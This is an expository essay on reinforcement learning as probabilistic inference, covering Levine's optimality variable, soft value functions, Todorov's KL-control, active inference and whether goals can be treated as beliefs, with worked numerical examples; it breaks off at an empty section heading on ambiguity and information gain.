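# Reinforcement learning as probabilistic inference: what it shows about goals and beliefs

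## How a reward is turned into a likelihood

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents that act repeatedly in an environment and receive numerical rewards for their actions. The agent may be a chess program, a robot arm or pricing software, and the aim is to find a rule of behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. The usual description of the problem has one part about the world (what will happen after each action) and another about the goal (how good that would be).

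Control as inference rewrites the reinforcement learning problem using only probabilities. One assumes that the agent succeeded and asks what it probably did, rather than asking which actions bring the most reward. The reward determines the likelihood of an imaginary observation, "this step was optimal", and the ordinary rules for reasoning from evidence then yield a policy. Some researchers call the same idea "planning as inference" when they apply it to plans.

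Engineers adopted this reformulation because it let them apply existing inference algorithms to decision problems. It also raises the philosophical question of whether goals and knowledge are different things. Knowledge of the world usually takes the form of probabilities, which change as evidence comes in, and the reformulation suggests that goals can be written as a kind of evidence too.

### The terms

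The standard setting is the Markov decision process, which models a decision problem using states, actions, dynamics and rewards. A *state* s describes everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next, such as the position on a chessboard. An *action* a is an option available to the agent in that state. The *dynamics*, p(s′ | s, a), are the probabilities of the next state s′ given the present state and action, and an agent's own version of them is its world-knowledge. The *reward* r(s, a) is a number for taking action a in state s. A *policy*, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. A policy and the dynamics together produce *trajectories*, which are sequences of states and actions from the first step to the last. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the aim is to find the policy whose trajectories have the highest total reward on average.

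Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that reinforcement-learning researchers use "model" to mean the dynamics and the reward function, while economists use it to mean a specification of preferences, beliefs, constraints and an equilibrium concept. Both definitions list what the agent wants separately from how the world works, or how the agent believes it works.

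A *prior* is the probability of a hypothesis before some evidence arrives. The *likelihood* is the probability of that evidence under each hypothesis. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the products to sum to one, which gives the *posterior*. Suppose a doctor considers two illnesses equally probable, and a rash appears in 80% of cases of one and 20% of cases of the other. After seeing the rash, the doctor should assign the first illness a probability of 80%. The *KL divergence* (for Kullback and Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution q lies from another, p. It is the average of log q(x) − log p(x) when x is drawn from q. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. All logarithms here are natural.

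### The optimality variable

The clearest derivation is in a tutorial by the Berkeley roboticist Sergey Levine. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, starts from a probabilistic model that contains only states, actions and dynamics. Such a model can predict what follows from what, but nothing in it marks one trajectory as better than another. Levine therefore adds an invented yes-or-no variable for each time step, the *optimality variable* O, whose "yes" stands for "this step was optimal". He sets its probability by the reward:

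p(O = 1 | s, a) = exp(r(s, a))

A step with reward 0 is then optimal with certainty, a step with reward −1 with probability 0.37, and a step with reward −3 with probability 0.05. Nobody observes this variable. The calculation assumes that every step was optimal and works out which trajectories are probable given that assumption.

The exponential looks arbitrary, and Levine concedes as much before showing what it accomplishes. The merit of a trajectory is a sum of rewards, whereas the joint probability of many separate "yes" reports is a product. The exponential function turns sums into products. With equal prior probabilities for all actions, Bayes' rule therefore gives

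p(τ | every step optimal) ∝ [ p(s₁) × the product of p(s′ | s, a) over all steps ] × exp(total reward of τ)

where τ is a trajectory, s₁ its first state, and the sign ∝ means "proportional to". The square bracket contains the probability that the world would produce these states in response to these actions. The last factor contains the goal.

Matters are simplest when the dynamics are deterministic, so that each action in each state has exactly one possible result. Given the starting state, the bracket is then 1 for every trajectory that can happen and 0 for every trajectory that cannot. Among the possible trajectories, probability is proportional to exp(total reward). The trajectory with the highest reward is the most probable one, and the others fall off exponentially as their reward declines. Picking out the single most probable trajectory is thus the same task as finding the best plan.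 (When chance plays a part in the dynamics, conditioning on success also shifts the probabilities of what the world does, and the equivalence needs repair.)

In a single choice between an action with reward 0 and one with reward −1, the likelihoods of success are 1 and 0.368. Each action has probability one half before conditioning on success. Afterwards, the better action has probability 1/1.368, or 73%, and the worse one has 27%. This is the same calculation as the doctor's, with the reward in place of the rash.

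### Working backwards from success

Most applications need a policy, which covers every state the agent might reach, and not just a plan from one starting point. The quantity to compute is the probability of each action in a state, given that all steps from there to the end are optimal. Levine obtains it with a standard procedure from the theory of hidden Markov models, in which information passes backwards along the chain of time steps in the form of *messages*. A message here is a probability of success. Write β(s, a) for the probability that every remaining step is optimal if the agent is in state s and takes action a, and β(s) for the same probability before the action is known. With deterministic dynamics, and with s′ as the state to which the action leads, the rules are:

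β(s, a) = exp(r(s, a)) × β(s′)

β(s) = the sum over actions of p(a | s) × β(s, a)

π(a | s) = p(a | s) × β(s, a) / β(s)

The last step has no s′, so β(s, a) is exp(r(s, a)). The calculation then goes backward to the first step. The factor p(a | s) is the *action prior*, the probability of each action before conditioning on success. Levine assumes it is uniform and says this loses no generality because the reward can absorb any other prior. The third rule is Bayes' rule again, with the action prior as the prior, β(s, a) as the likelihood and the policy as the posterior.

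Take a tree with two steps. The first move, left or right, has no reward of its own. After left, the agent chooses between a final reward of 0 and one of −3. After right, both options give −1. The success message for the state on the left is the average of exp(0) = 1 and exp(−3) = 0.050, which is 0.525. The message on the right is exp(−1) = 0.368. The posterior probability of going left is 0.525/(0.525 + 0.368), or 59%. An agent that has gone left then picks the reward of 0 with probability 95%. Weighting the complete trajectories directly gives the same answer:

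| Trajectory | Total reward | exp(total reward) | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then the good option | 0 | 1.000 | 56.0% |
| Left, then the bad option | −3 | 0.050 | 2.8% |
| Right, then either option (each) | −1 | 0.368 | 20.6% |

The figure of 59% is lower than the 73% that a one-unit advantage gave in the single choice above, even though the best result on the left also beats the best result on the right by one unit. The difference arises because the message 0.525 is the success rate of an agent that goes left and then chooses its next action from the action prior, which is a coin toss. Such an agent gets the −3 half the time. This possible mistake lowers the probability of going left, even though the resulting policy would rarely make it.

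Taking logarithms brings the familiar apparatus of reinforcement learning back into view. Levine defines Q(s, a) as log β(s, a) and V(s) as log β(s). The first message rule becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

which is the Bellman equation, the basic recursion of the field: the worth of an action is its immediate reward plus the worth of the state to which it leads. In the ordinary theory the worth of a state is the highest Q among the available actions. Here it is instead

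V(s) = log of the sum over actions of p(a | s) × exp(Q(s, a))

When one action is far better than the rest, this expression is close to the maximum, apart from a constant that depends on the prior. When the actions have similar values, it blends those values. Levine therefore calls V and Q *soft* value functions. The soft value of a state is the logarithm of the probability of success from that state, and it takes the place of the ordinary value. In the tree, the soft values are −0.645 on the left and −1 on the right, where the ordinary values would be 0 and −1.

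Levine's formula for V leaves out the constant factor of the uniform prior, so his soft values are higher by the logarithm of the number of actions at each remaining decision. This doesn't change the policy if every state offers the same number of actions, but it can otherwise. If the right-hand branch of the tree offered only one option instead of two equivalent ones, the rule with the prior would still put 59% on left, while the rule without it would put 74% there, because a plain sum gives a state a higher value just for having more options.

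### Reward plus entropy

A policy that goes right 41% of the time, when going left and choosing well is plainly better, does not maximise expected reward. It maximises something else, and the KL divergence shows what. In a deterministic world, a policy π produces each possible trajectory with a probability q(τ) that is just the product of π(a | s) along the way. The posterior probability of the same trajectory is exp(total reward)/Z, where Z is the sum of exp(total reward) over all possible trajectories. Levine measures the distance from q to the posterior. With the constant Z included, the result is

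expected total reward + expected total entropy of the policy = log Z − KL(q ‖ posterior)

Entropy, the average of −log π(a | s), measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices. It is 0 if one action is certain and 0.693 if two actions are equally likely. Since Z does not depend on the policy and a KL divergence is never negative, the left-hand side is greatest exactly when q equals the posterior. Conditioning on success therefore solves the original optimisation problem with an entropy term added, which is called *maximum-entropy reinforcement learning*.

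The single choice between rewards of 0 and −1 agrees with the algebra. The posterior policy, which takes the better action 73% of the time and the worse one 27%, has an expected reward of −0.269 and an entropy of 0.582. These add up to 0.313, which is log 1.368. Always taking the better action gives a lower total of 0, because its reward and entropy are both 0. Tossing a coin has an expected reward of −0.5 and an entropy of 0.693, for a total of 0.193, which is also lower than the posterior's.

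One can also write the same objective as reward minus a penalty for departing from the action prior, because the KL divergence from a uniform prior is a constant minus the entropy. On the left side of the tree, the second-step policy has an expected reward of −0.142 and a KL divergence of 0.502 from the coin-toss prior, and the difference is −0.645, the soft value already found. The soft value is therefore both the log-probability that an agent acting from the prior would succeed and the highest attainable value of expected reward minus KL divergence from the prior.

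Levine distinguishes the maximum-entropy objective from two common techniques that are similar to it. In Boltzmann exploration, an agent also picks actions with probability proportional to exp(Q), but it learns its Q-values with the ordinary hard maximum, so the randomness is only for exploration. Entropy regularisation, as practitioners often implement it, rewards a policy for choosing actions more randomly in the states it happens to visit. The maximum-entropy objective also favours trajectories that lead to states where the policy can act randomly without losing much reward.

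Inference is exactly equivalent to the maximum-entropy problem, but getting from there to ordinary reinforcement learning requires a further parameter.

### Temperature, sign and scale

That parameter is the *temperature* α, the number that divides the reward before the exponential:

p(O = 1 | s, a) = exp(r(s, a)/α)

The objective becomes expected reward plus α times entropy. As the temperature α falls towards zero, the entropy term matters less and the policy gets closer to always taking the best action. At a temperature of 0.2, a reward of −1 acts like −5, and the probabilities in the single choice change from 73% and 27% to 99.3% and 0.7%. In the two-step tree, the probability of left rises from 59% to 98.7%. *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) likewise recovers the traditional algorithms in the limit of zero temperature.

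Levine remarks that the temperature adds no generality, since one can always multiply the rewards by 1/α instead. In ordinary reinforcement learning, multiplying every reward by five doesn't change which policy is best, but in the inference version it turns a mild inclination into a near-certainty. The reward function in control as inference therefore also specifies how consistently the agent will act on a given difference in reward, which the ordinary reward function does not.

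The definition of the optimality variable also needs a restriction. Probabilities cannot exceed one, so exp(r) can be a probability only if no reward is above zero. If the rewards have an upper limit, one can meet the condition by subtracting the largest reward from all of them. Over a fixed number of steps this lowers the total of every trajectory by the same amount and leaves the posterior as it was. (If trajectories differed in length, the subtraction would penalise the longer ones.)

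Levine's alternative drops the requirement that exp(r) be a probability. An *undirected* model assigns a non-negative weight, or factor, to each combination of variables and multiplies the weights together. Only their ratios matter, so they can be arbitrarily large. With a factor exp(r(s, a)) on each state-action pair, the model no longer needs the optimality variable, and the trajectory distribution and the policy stay the same. Brian Ziebart used this form in 2010, and Levine treats the choice between the two as a notational convenience. The choice matters for the question about goals and knowledge, however, because the reward is the likelihood of an observation in the directed model but only a weight on trajectories in the undirected one, which contains no observation. The algebra alone therefore cannot establish that a reward is evidence of something.

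Discounting can be treated as part of an agent's goal or as part of its world. Most of reinforcement learning multiplies rewards by a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, for every step of delay, so that later rewards count for less. This is naturally read as impatience, a feature of what the agent wants. Levine notes that one can equally build discounting into the dynamics, so that at every step, whatever the agent does, the process has probability 1 − γ of entering a final state with no further reward. The agent solves the same equations whether it cares less about later rewards or expects that the process may end before they arrive.

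### Where the translation came from

The oldest versions used a linear likelihood rather than an exponential one. In *A Method for Using Belief Networks as Influence Diagrams*, Cooper (1988) took graphs that combine uncertain quantities with a decision and a value, and replaced the value with a yes-or-no variable whose probability of success rises linearly from 0 at the worst outcome to 1 at the best. The action most likely to succeed is then always the one with the highest expected value. In his example, values run from −3 to 7, and the better action given the evidence has a success probability of 0.51. This converts back to an expected value of 10 × 0.51 − 3 = 2.1, which matches the conventional method. Dayan and Hinton (1997), in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, related an early learning procedure of Hinton's to expectation-maximisation, a statistical method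 for fitting models with unobserved variables, and showed conditions under which the procedure is guaranteed to raise the average reward. Attias (2003), in *Planning by Probabilistic Inference*, treated actions as hidden variables with priors and computed their posterior given that the agent reaches a goal state within a set number of steps. Toussaint and Storkey (2006), in *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*, objected that the number of steps was arbitrary and that the most probable action sequence need not maximise expected reward. They instead modelled the process as stopping at a random time, with success possible only at the final step. If the probability of stopping after T steps is (1 − γ)γ^T, the probability of success equals (1 − γ) times the expected discounted reward, so maximising one maximises the other. On a maze of 100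 by 100 cells, where a fifth of all moves went astray, their method found the same policies as two classical algorithms in the states that the agent had more than a negligible chance of visiting.

The exponential version grew out of control theory. Levine traces it to Rudolf Kalman, who showed in 1960 that an algorithm for estimating a system's past states could also control the system if the dynamics were linear and the costs quadratic. Hilbert Kappen's *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory* (2005) borrowed a technique from quantum physics, and *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) credits him with showing that it solves a certain class of control problems with random disturbances. Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006), let the agent adjust the environment's transition probabilities directly,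 at a cost equal to the KL divergence from the uncontrolled probabilities. He found that the exponential of the value function then obeys a linear equation. The backward messages are also linear, since β is the exponential of the soft value and computing it takes only addition and multiplication by fixed numbers. Ziebart and colleagues used exponential weights in 2008 for the inverse problem of inferring a reward from observed behaviour, and in 2010 Ziebart explained the connection with probabilistic models at length. Levine's tutorial put these approaches into a common notation.

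Researchers have translated reward into likelihood in several ways, and the differences affect what the translation can prove. The linear versions of Cooper and of Toussaint and Storkey preserve the ordinary objective exactly. The exponential version changes the objective, but its likelihoods multiply conveniently over time. The decision problem itself does not require Levine's definition of success, and others are in use. Millidge and colleagues observe that one popular planning method counts a trajectory as optimal only if its total reward exceeds some threshold. Tolpin (2026), in *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, drops optimality variables, which he calls fictitious observations, and assigns each whole policy a probability proportional to the exponential of its expected reward. An agent's randomness then expresses uncertainty about which policy is best. For the first move in the two-step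 tree, his rule gives the same 59%.

### Three senses of "distinguishable"

Whether goals and knowledge are different depends on where one looks. Goals and world-knowledge are *separate in the formula* if the equations have a term for each, so that one can change the reward without changing the dynamics. Levine's trajectory posterior appears to meet this condition, with the dynamics inside the bracket and the reward in the exponential, although some quantities, such as the discount factor, could go in either part.

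The two terms are *recoverable from behaviour* if a record of what the agent does determines both of them uniquely. Economists call this problem identification. Rawat describes it as the question of whether data can distinguish the true model from others that would produce the same observations, and calls it the defining challenge of his discipline. An observer of the agent in the two-step tree sees only how often it goes left, and many pairs of terms could produce the figure of 59%, so a formula with two separate terms does not guarantee that they can be recovered.

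They are *separate inside the network* if a trained neural network stores the two in different parts or representations, so that an intervention could change one without the other. This depends on the network's physical mechanism, which the equations don't specify. Millidge and colleagues distinguish methods that carry out the inference afresh for each situation from *amortised* methods, which train a function to map the state directly to the result of that inference. An amortised network could output 59% for left and 41% for right, as the formula requires, without storing a reward or a model of the tree.

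There are three views on these questions. The first is that goals are a kind of belief. On this view, wanting an outcome means having a preference prior, a prior probability distribution over outcomes under which the agent expects the ones it wants. The second is that the reward remains a separate part of the model even after it is rewritten as a likelihood. The third is that behaviour determines only a combination of goals and beliefs, so an agent with different goals and suitably different beliefs would act in the same way.

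## The view that goals are a kind of belief

Those who hold that goals are a kind of belief can start from an identity that applies to any agent with a utility function, a rule U that gives each outcome w a number for how good it is. If there are finitely many outcomes, one can define

P(w) = exp(U(w)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(U(w)) over all outcomes, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives U(w) = log P(w) + log Z. The last term is the same for every outcome and so cannot affect any choice. An agent that maximises expected utility is therefore also maximising the expected log-probability of what happens, with the probabilities taken from P. This P is a "wanted" distribution. It is separate from the agent's estimate of what will actually happen, which still supplies the weights for the expectation.

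### Utility as description length

John Wentworth (2021) interpreted the identity in terms of description length in the LessWrong post *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*. An efficient code uses short strings for common states and long ones for rare states, as Morse code uses a single dot for "e" and four symbols for "q". The ideal length for a state with probability P(w) is −log₂ P(w) bits. Maximising the expected log-probability that the wanted distribution assigns to the world is therefore the same as minimising the average number of bits needed to describe the world in a code built for that distribution. In Wentworth's example, someone wants to build a house. Under a model in which there is probably a house, a finished house has a short description and a pile of lumber has a long one, so the builder shortens the description by turning the lumber into a house.

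Suppose that a building plot can end up with a house (utility 2), a shed (utility 1), a collapsed frame (utility 0) or the untouched lumber (utility 0). With powers of 2 in place of powers of e, so that the lengths are whole bits, the weights are 4, 2, 1 and 1. The wanted probabilities are then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and the code lengths are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits. Five plans compare as follows, with entropy and divergence also in bits:

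| Plan | Expected utility | Expected code length | Entropy of the outcome | Divergence from the wanted distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House for certain | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| House with probability 3/4, otherwise lumber | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| All four outcomes, with their wanted probabilities | 1.25 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0 |
| Shed for certain | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Do nothing: lumber for certain | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

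Expected utility and expected code length add up to 3 for every plan, so a plan with higher expected utility has a shorter expected code length. The last two columns show how Wentworth splits the code length into the entropy of what happens and its KL divergence from the wanted distribution. A utility maximiser benefits from making the world more predictable and from making it resemble the wanted distribution, but these can conflict. The third plan matches the wanted distribution exactly, yet two other plans have higher expected utility.

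Wentworth closes this gap by describing the world differently. Suppose an agent can let either a coin or a die determine some outcome. The die gives the outcome more entropy. The new description includes the results of both the coin flip and the die roll, which happen whatever the agent does, and the agent chooses only which result counts. The total entropy is then the same for both choices. The wanted distribution treats the added results as equally likely, so they do not affect the agent's preferences. In this larger description, maximising expected utility is exactly the same as bringing the world's distribution as close as possible to the wanted one.

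Commenters on the post pointed out two limits. Daniel Kokotajlo asked about utilities with no upper bound, such as the number of paperclips. The exponentials may then add up to infinity, in which case no wanted distribution exists in the ordinary sense. Wentworth replied that one can leave the weights unnormalised and track only how many more bits one outcome needs than another. This preserves the agent's choices but gives relative odds instead of probabilities. Another commenter, localdeity, objected that optimising need not compress anything much. If an agent dislikes a random quarter of 2¹⁰⁰ possible states and is content with the rest, keeping the world within the acceptable states saves only 0.42 of a bit out of 100. The count is correct, and it shows that "compression" is a natural description only of demanding goals. The identity still holds, because in the code for the wanted distribution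 an acceptable state takes one bit less than a disliked one when their utilities differ by one.

The forum post *On Goal-Models* proposes a more ambitious version of the idea, in which a goal is the same type of thing as a world-model but represents how the agent wants the world to be. The post describes utility functions as "global but shallow" because they score every possible world, usually by a few simple features such as the goods people consume. Goal-models are instead "local but deep". An architect, for example, may know in detail how the parts of a cathedral should fit together, and can tell which change would bring the building closer to that ideal, but may have no sensible way to score an arbitrary building or to compare gambles between two imperfect cathedrals. The post acknowledges that the proposal is not yet fully formed. The proposal also goes beyond the identity, because a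 wanted distribution assigns a probability to every outcome and so is as global as the utility function it came from.

### When the cost of acting is a divergence

On the building plot, effort was free. Control theorists have found a class of problems in which the cost of effort is itself a comparison between two probability distributions, which brings more of the decision problem into the language of probability. Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, develops his earlier scheme, in which the agent sets the transition probabilities u(x′ | x) directly. If left alone, the system follows its *passive dynamics* p(x′ | x), for example a random walk. At each step the agent pays

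cost = q(x) + KL(u ‖ p)

The first term measures how undesirable the state is, and the second measures how far the agent has moved the system's behavior from its passive dynamics. A transition that is impossible under the passive dynamics would make the second term infinite, so the agent cannot just jump to its goal.

Todorov's simplest example is a coin toss in which heads costs 1 and tails costs nothing. The coin is fair unless the agent biases it. Leaving it fair has an expected cost of 0.5. Rigging it to land tails every time removes the state cost but adds a divergence cost of 0.693. The total cost is lowest, at 0.380, when the agent reduces the probability of heads to 27%. Conditioning on success gave the same probability to an action with a reward of −1 when the alternative had a reward of 0.

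For problems with many steps, let v(x) be the lowest expected total cost from state x onwards. Todorov calls z(x) = exp(−v(x)) the *desirability* of the state and derives

z(x) = exp(−q(x)) × the sum over x′ of p(x′ | x) × z(x′)

u(x′ | x) ∝ p(x′ | x) × z(x′)

The second line has the form of Bayes' rule, with the passive dynamics as the prior and the desirability of the next state as the likelihood. The first line is the linear equation mentioned earlier, which is quick to solve. On a map of 190,914 internet routers, Todorov's method found the shortest path lengths about five times faster than dynamic programming, the standard technique of working backwards from the goal. The method requires a special form of cost, but Todorov also translated an ordinary problem about when to repair a machine approximately into that form. The resulting policy did 0.9% worse than the optimal one, while a random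 policy did 64% worse.

Todorov's divergence covers one step at a time. Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, wrote the whole cost of a trajectory as a single divergence. They multiply the probability of each trajectory under the passive dynamics by the exponential of minus its total state cost:

ψ(τ) = p(τ) × exp(−total state cost of τ)

The expected cost of controlling the system is then KL(u ‖ ψ), where u is the distribution over trajectories that the agent brings about. It is lowest when u = ψ/Z, where Z is the sum of ψ over all trajectories. This controller does try to make the world match a wanted distribution. If the four outcomes on the building plot were equally likely under the passive dynamics, and the state costs were the negatives of the utilities (in units that make the weights 4, 2, 1 and 1), it would choose the third plan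 in the table. A utility maximiser with no control cost would choose the plan that makes the house certain.

A block-stacking task from the same paper shows how closely a goal can resemble knowledge. An agent has eight steps to move a tower of four blocks, one block at a time, from one position to another on a ring of four positions. Kappen and colleagues set all state costs to zero, fixed the first and last configurations in the model as one fixes observed data, and inferred the moves in between. In the most probable plan, the agent spread the blocks out until each position held one, then rebuilt the tower at the target. The agent knew the starting configuration and was meant to achieve the final one, but both entered the calculation as fixed values of variables.

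However, the goal remains a separate term in the general formulation. The designer must supply Todorov's q(x) and Kappen and colleagues' state costs. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* uses the framework as a model of the brain and likewise maximises reward minus λ times the divergence from a default policy, where the constant λ acts as the temperature. Since the divergence accounts only for the cost of acting, something else must explain why the agent acts at all.

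### Control and estimation as dual problems

Estimation means working out a system's hidden state from noisy measurements, as a navigation system does with a ship's position. Control means steering the system. Kalman showed that the two problems match mathematically when the dynamics are linear and the costs are quadratic. According to *Canonical Cortical Circuits and the Duality of Bayesian Inference and Optimal Control* (2021), textbooks treated this match as a matter of mathematical beauty.

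In *General duality between optimal control and estimation* (2008), Todorov argued that Kalman's matching was an artefact of that special case, and he replaced it with one that generalises. Let v(x) again be the lowest expected cost from state x, and let r(x) be the probability of all future measurements given that the system is in x. If the cost of each state is minus the logarithm of the probability of the measurement there, then r(x) is proportional to exp(−v(x)). A costly state in the control problem corresponds to a state in the estimation problem that would make the measurements improbable. Todorov's version pairs the steepness of the costs with the inverse of the estimator's uncertainty, whereas Kalman's had paired it with the uncertainty itself. A strong preference therefore corresponds to a confident estimate, as one would expect if goals were a kind of belief.

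Todorov found control counterparts for a general family of estimation problems, but he found estimation counterparts only for control problems in which, roughly speaking, the agent incurs little penalty for pushing the system in directions where random noise already pushes it. He conjectured that other control problems may have no estimation counterpart. Some problems about goals may therefore have no exact translation of this kind into problems about evidence.

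Todorov's chapter on the brain, *Parallels between sensory and motor information processing*, illustrates the idea with someone who wants to be holding a coffee cup one second from now. He imagines that the second has passed, adds a "fictive" measurement of the fingers around the cup, and asks which muscle activations a second earlier must have led to it. He also lists differences between perception and control. Perception receives a steady stream of detailed data, while a goal usually supplies one incomplete measurement at the end. Perception may also have to keep track of things that are irrelevant to grasping the cup, such as the picture on the wall. He concludes that sensory and motor systems may share computations, algorithms and neural representations. The goal still differs from the other measurements in being fictive, because at the time of the decision the person has not felt their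 fingers close around the cup.

### Active inference and the preference prior

*Active inference*, a theory of the brain developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, does without the fictive measurement. The agent has a probabilistic model of how hidden states of the world produce its sensations. It perceives by adjusting its beliefs to fit those sensations, and acts to make its sensations fit its beliefs. Both reduce *surprise*, which is minus the log-probability of its sensations under the model. Goals enter the model as a preference prior. According to *Decision, Inference, and Information*, control as inference encodes costs as likelihoods on trajectories, whereas active inference represents preferences directly as priors over observations.

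*What is value* (Friston, Adams and Montague, 2012) argues that "value is evidence", meaning the log-probability of observations under the agent's own model. It argues this partly because reward-based explanations of behaviour are, in its view, circular. Optimal behaviour maximises value, but value is just whatever function optimal behaviour maximises. Prior beliefs, the paper argues, have an origin that one can investigate, since they come from slower processes, including learning over a lifetime and natural selection over generations. The charge of circularity is fair against a theory that infers the value function from the behaviour it is meant to explain. It has less force where the reward is specified independently, as in a chess program. A preference prior inferred from behaviour would be circular in the same way.

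They give two ways of replacing rewards with priors. In the first, the agent expects the state transitions that an optimal policy would produce, and it takes whichever action makes the expected observation most likely. This can reproduce any optimal policy, but only because the modeller has put the policy into the prior. To know which transitions to put there, someone must first solve the original problem, which includes a reward. The construction therefore shows that the agent can act without using a reward function, but not how to specify its behaviour without one.

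The second construction leaves the planning to the agent. Friston and colleagues illustrate it with a car that has to park partway up a hill that is too steep for its engine. The car must first drive away from its target, up the opposite slope, to gain momentum. Their model divides position and velocity into 1,024 states and allows five levels of force. It has four sets of parameters:

- A, the probabilities of observations given the hidden state;
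- B, the transition probabilities for each level of force;
- c, a prior over the final state, concentrated on the parking place with zero velocity;
- d, a prior over the levels of force, in which one can express the cost of using them.

The agent infers which forces would take it from its present position to the final position it expects. Every parameter is a probability, and there is no reward function. But one could still change where the agent parks by altering c and leaving A and B unchanged, so goals and knowledge about the world remain separate in the formula.

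Friston and colleagues also claim that prior beliefs can specify behaviour that no value function could, because a value function over states can only direct motion towards better states, whereas walking and handwriting involve cyclical movement. This is a limitation of value functions defined on single states. By the identity at the start of this section, the logarithm of any prior over whole trajectories is a utility function over trajectories, so utilities can specify whatever such priors can.

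### From one mathematics to one kind of state

The results so far support the modest claim that the same mathematics can describe both goals and beliefs. A probability distribution can represent a utility function, and for a large class of problems an inference algorithm can find the best policy. The stronger claim is that goals and beliefs are the same kind of state. This would make desires unnecessary in psychology, because beliefs and the actions that make them come true would explain everything that desires are meant to explain. Statements in the active-inference literature suggest this stronger claim. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) describes all differences in behaviour as differences in the world-model, and says that any reinforcement-learning algorithm that fits the theory's assumptions can in principle be rewritten in this form.

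Friston and colleagues support replacing cost functions with prior beliefs by citing the *complete class theorem* from statistics. It states that every admissible decision rule, roughly one that can't be improved in some cases without doing worse in others, is the best rule for at least one pair of prior beliefs and cost function. As they point out, different pairs can lead to the same decisions. They resolve this ambiguity by putting everything into the prior. But as long as the prior rules nothing out, one can instead hold it fixed and put all the differences into the cost function. The theorem therefore allows a description in which only beliefs vary or one in which only desires vary.

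To get from the modest claim to the strong one, we must also assume that any probability distribution that guides action through inference is a belief. Many philosophers would reject this, because they identify beliefs partly by how they respond to evidence. An agent that expects a house on the plot and finds lumber should revise its expectation, but an agent that wants a house there should keep wanting it and change what is on the plot. Wentworth maintains this distinction. He uses one model for how the world will turn out given the agent's choices and a second for the wanted code, and he describes the second as deliberately "wrong". The agent's preferences also don't determine the second model's probabilities. Doubling the utilities on the building plot doesn't change what a utility maximiser chooses, but it raises the wanted probability of a house from 50% to 73%, and two forecasts that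 far apart could not both be accurate.

### Why such an agent does not sit still

The best-known objection to the strong claim is that an agent which expects what it wants has no reason to act. In the first of its two versions, which Leon Lang raised in his review of Wentworth's post, an agent that only wants to avoid surprise should find a dark room and stay there, since nothing is easier to predict. Friston and colleagues' framework answers this version, because surprise depends on the agent's prior. If the agent's prior is that it is fed and active, a dark, foodless room is very surprising, and in general "costly states are surprising and are avoided by action". In the building plot example, doing nothing leads to a perfectly predictable outcome, with an entropy of 0, but that outcome has the longest expected code length in the table, 3 bits.

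The second version, that an agent already confident it will have a house has no reason to build one, is harder to answer. Holders of the view can reply that the agent infers its actions from the outcome it expects. Suppose that building leads to a house with probability 0.9 and sitting still with probability 0.01, and that the agent initially considers the two equally likely. Given that there is a house in the end, the probability that the agent built it is 0.9/0.91, or about 99%. An agent that is sure of the house is therefore almost sure that it will build, and in active inference it acts to fulfil that expectation.

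The answer works only if ordinary evidence doesn't change the belief about the desired outcome. A builder who has failed ten times to build a house should expect to fail again, but may still want the house as much as ever. If failures lowered the preference prior as they would lower a forecast, the agent would gradually come to want whatever usually happened to it. Lang suggested that such an agent might start by predicting a desirable world, with a prediction algorithm so weak that it could become accurate only by changing the world, though he was not sure he believed this. Friston and colleagues' hierarchy of timescales offers a better defence. On their account, preference priors do change, but slowly, so a goal differs from a forecast in how fast it changes.

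Speed alone cannot account for cases in which an agent needs both a forecast and a wish about the same thing. A hiker without food may be 95% sure of going hungry tomorrow and want very much not to. No single distribution over tomorrow's hunger can express both. Active inference allows for this in practice. In *The anatomy of choice*, Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues have the agent believe that its actions will minimise the divergence between the states it desires and the states it can attain, which requires a distribution for each. Both distributions may be called beliefs, but the one over desired states has the role that other theories give to desire. The agent revises its distribution over attainable states when it learns about the world, and it chooses actions that bring that distribution closer to the desired one.

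## The view that the reward remains a separate part of the model

If an agent needs one distribution for the states it desires and another for the states it can attain, its goals and beliefs are still separate, even if a theorist calls both distributions beliefs. Those who hold the rival view think this is true in general. They accept that a reward can be written as a likelihood, but say it remains a separate part of the model. They claim only that goals and beliefs are separate in the formula.

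### Two places to put a goal

*On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) compares the two ways of writing a goal for an agent that has to infer the state from observations. The agent's model therefore includes p(o | s), the probability of each observation o in each state s, along with the dynamics. Nothing in the model so far favours one outcome over another.

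In control as inference, the agent adds the optimality variable as a separate part of its model and conditions on its being "yes". The dynamics and the sensor model p(o | s) stay as accurate as the agent can make them. In active inference, the agent has a biased distribution over observations, in which rewarding observations are probable, and no extra variable. Millidge (2021), in *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, calls the first encoding of value "exogenous" and the second "endogenous". An agent with the exogenous encoding infers what it will have done if it acts optimally, while one with the endogenous encoding infers what it will probably do, given that it firmly expects to observe desirable things.

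According to Millidge and colleagues, the biased model has lost a degree of freedom. Control as inference has one likelihood for the sensors and another for success, while an agent that writes its goal into its model of observations uses a single likelihood for both. Suppose a sensor reports the colour of a card correctly 90% of the time, and red and black cards are equally common. A report of "red" should make the agent 90% sure that the card is red. Suppose the agent wants to see red, so it multiplies the odds of a red report by nine for both kinds of card. In its model, a red card now produces a red report 98.8% of the time and a black card does so 50% of the time. If the agent also used this model for perception, a red report would make it only 66% sure that the card is red.

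### Ambiguity and information gain

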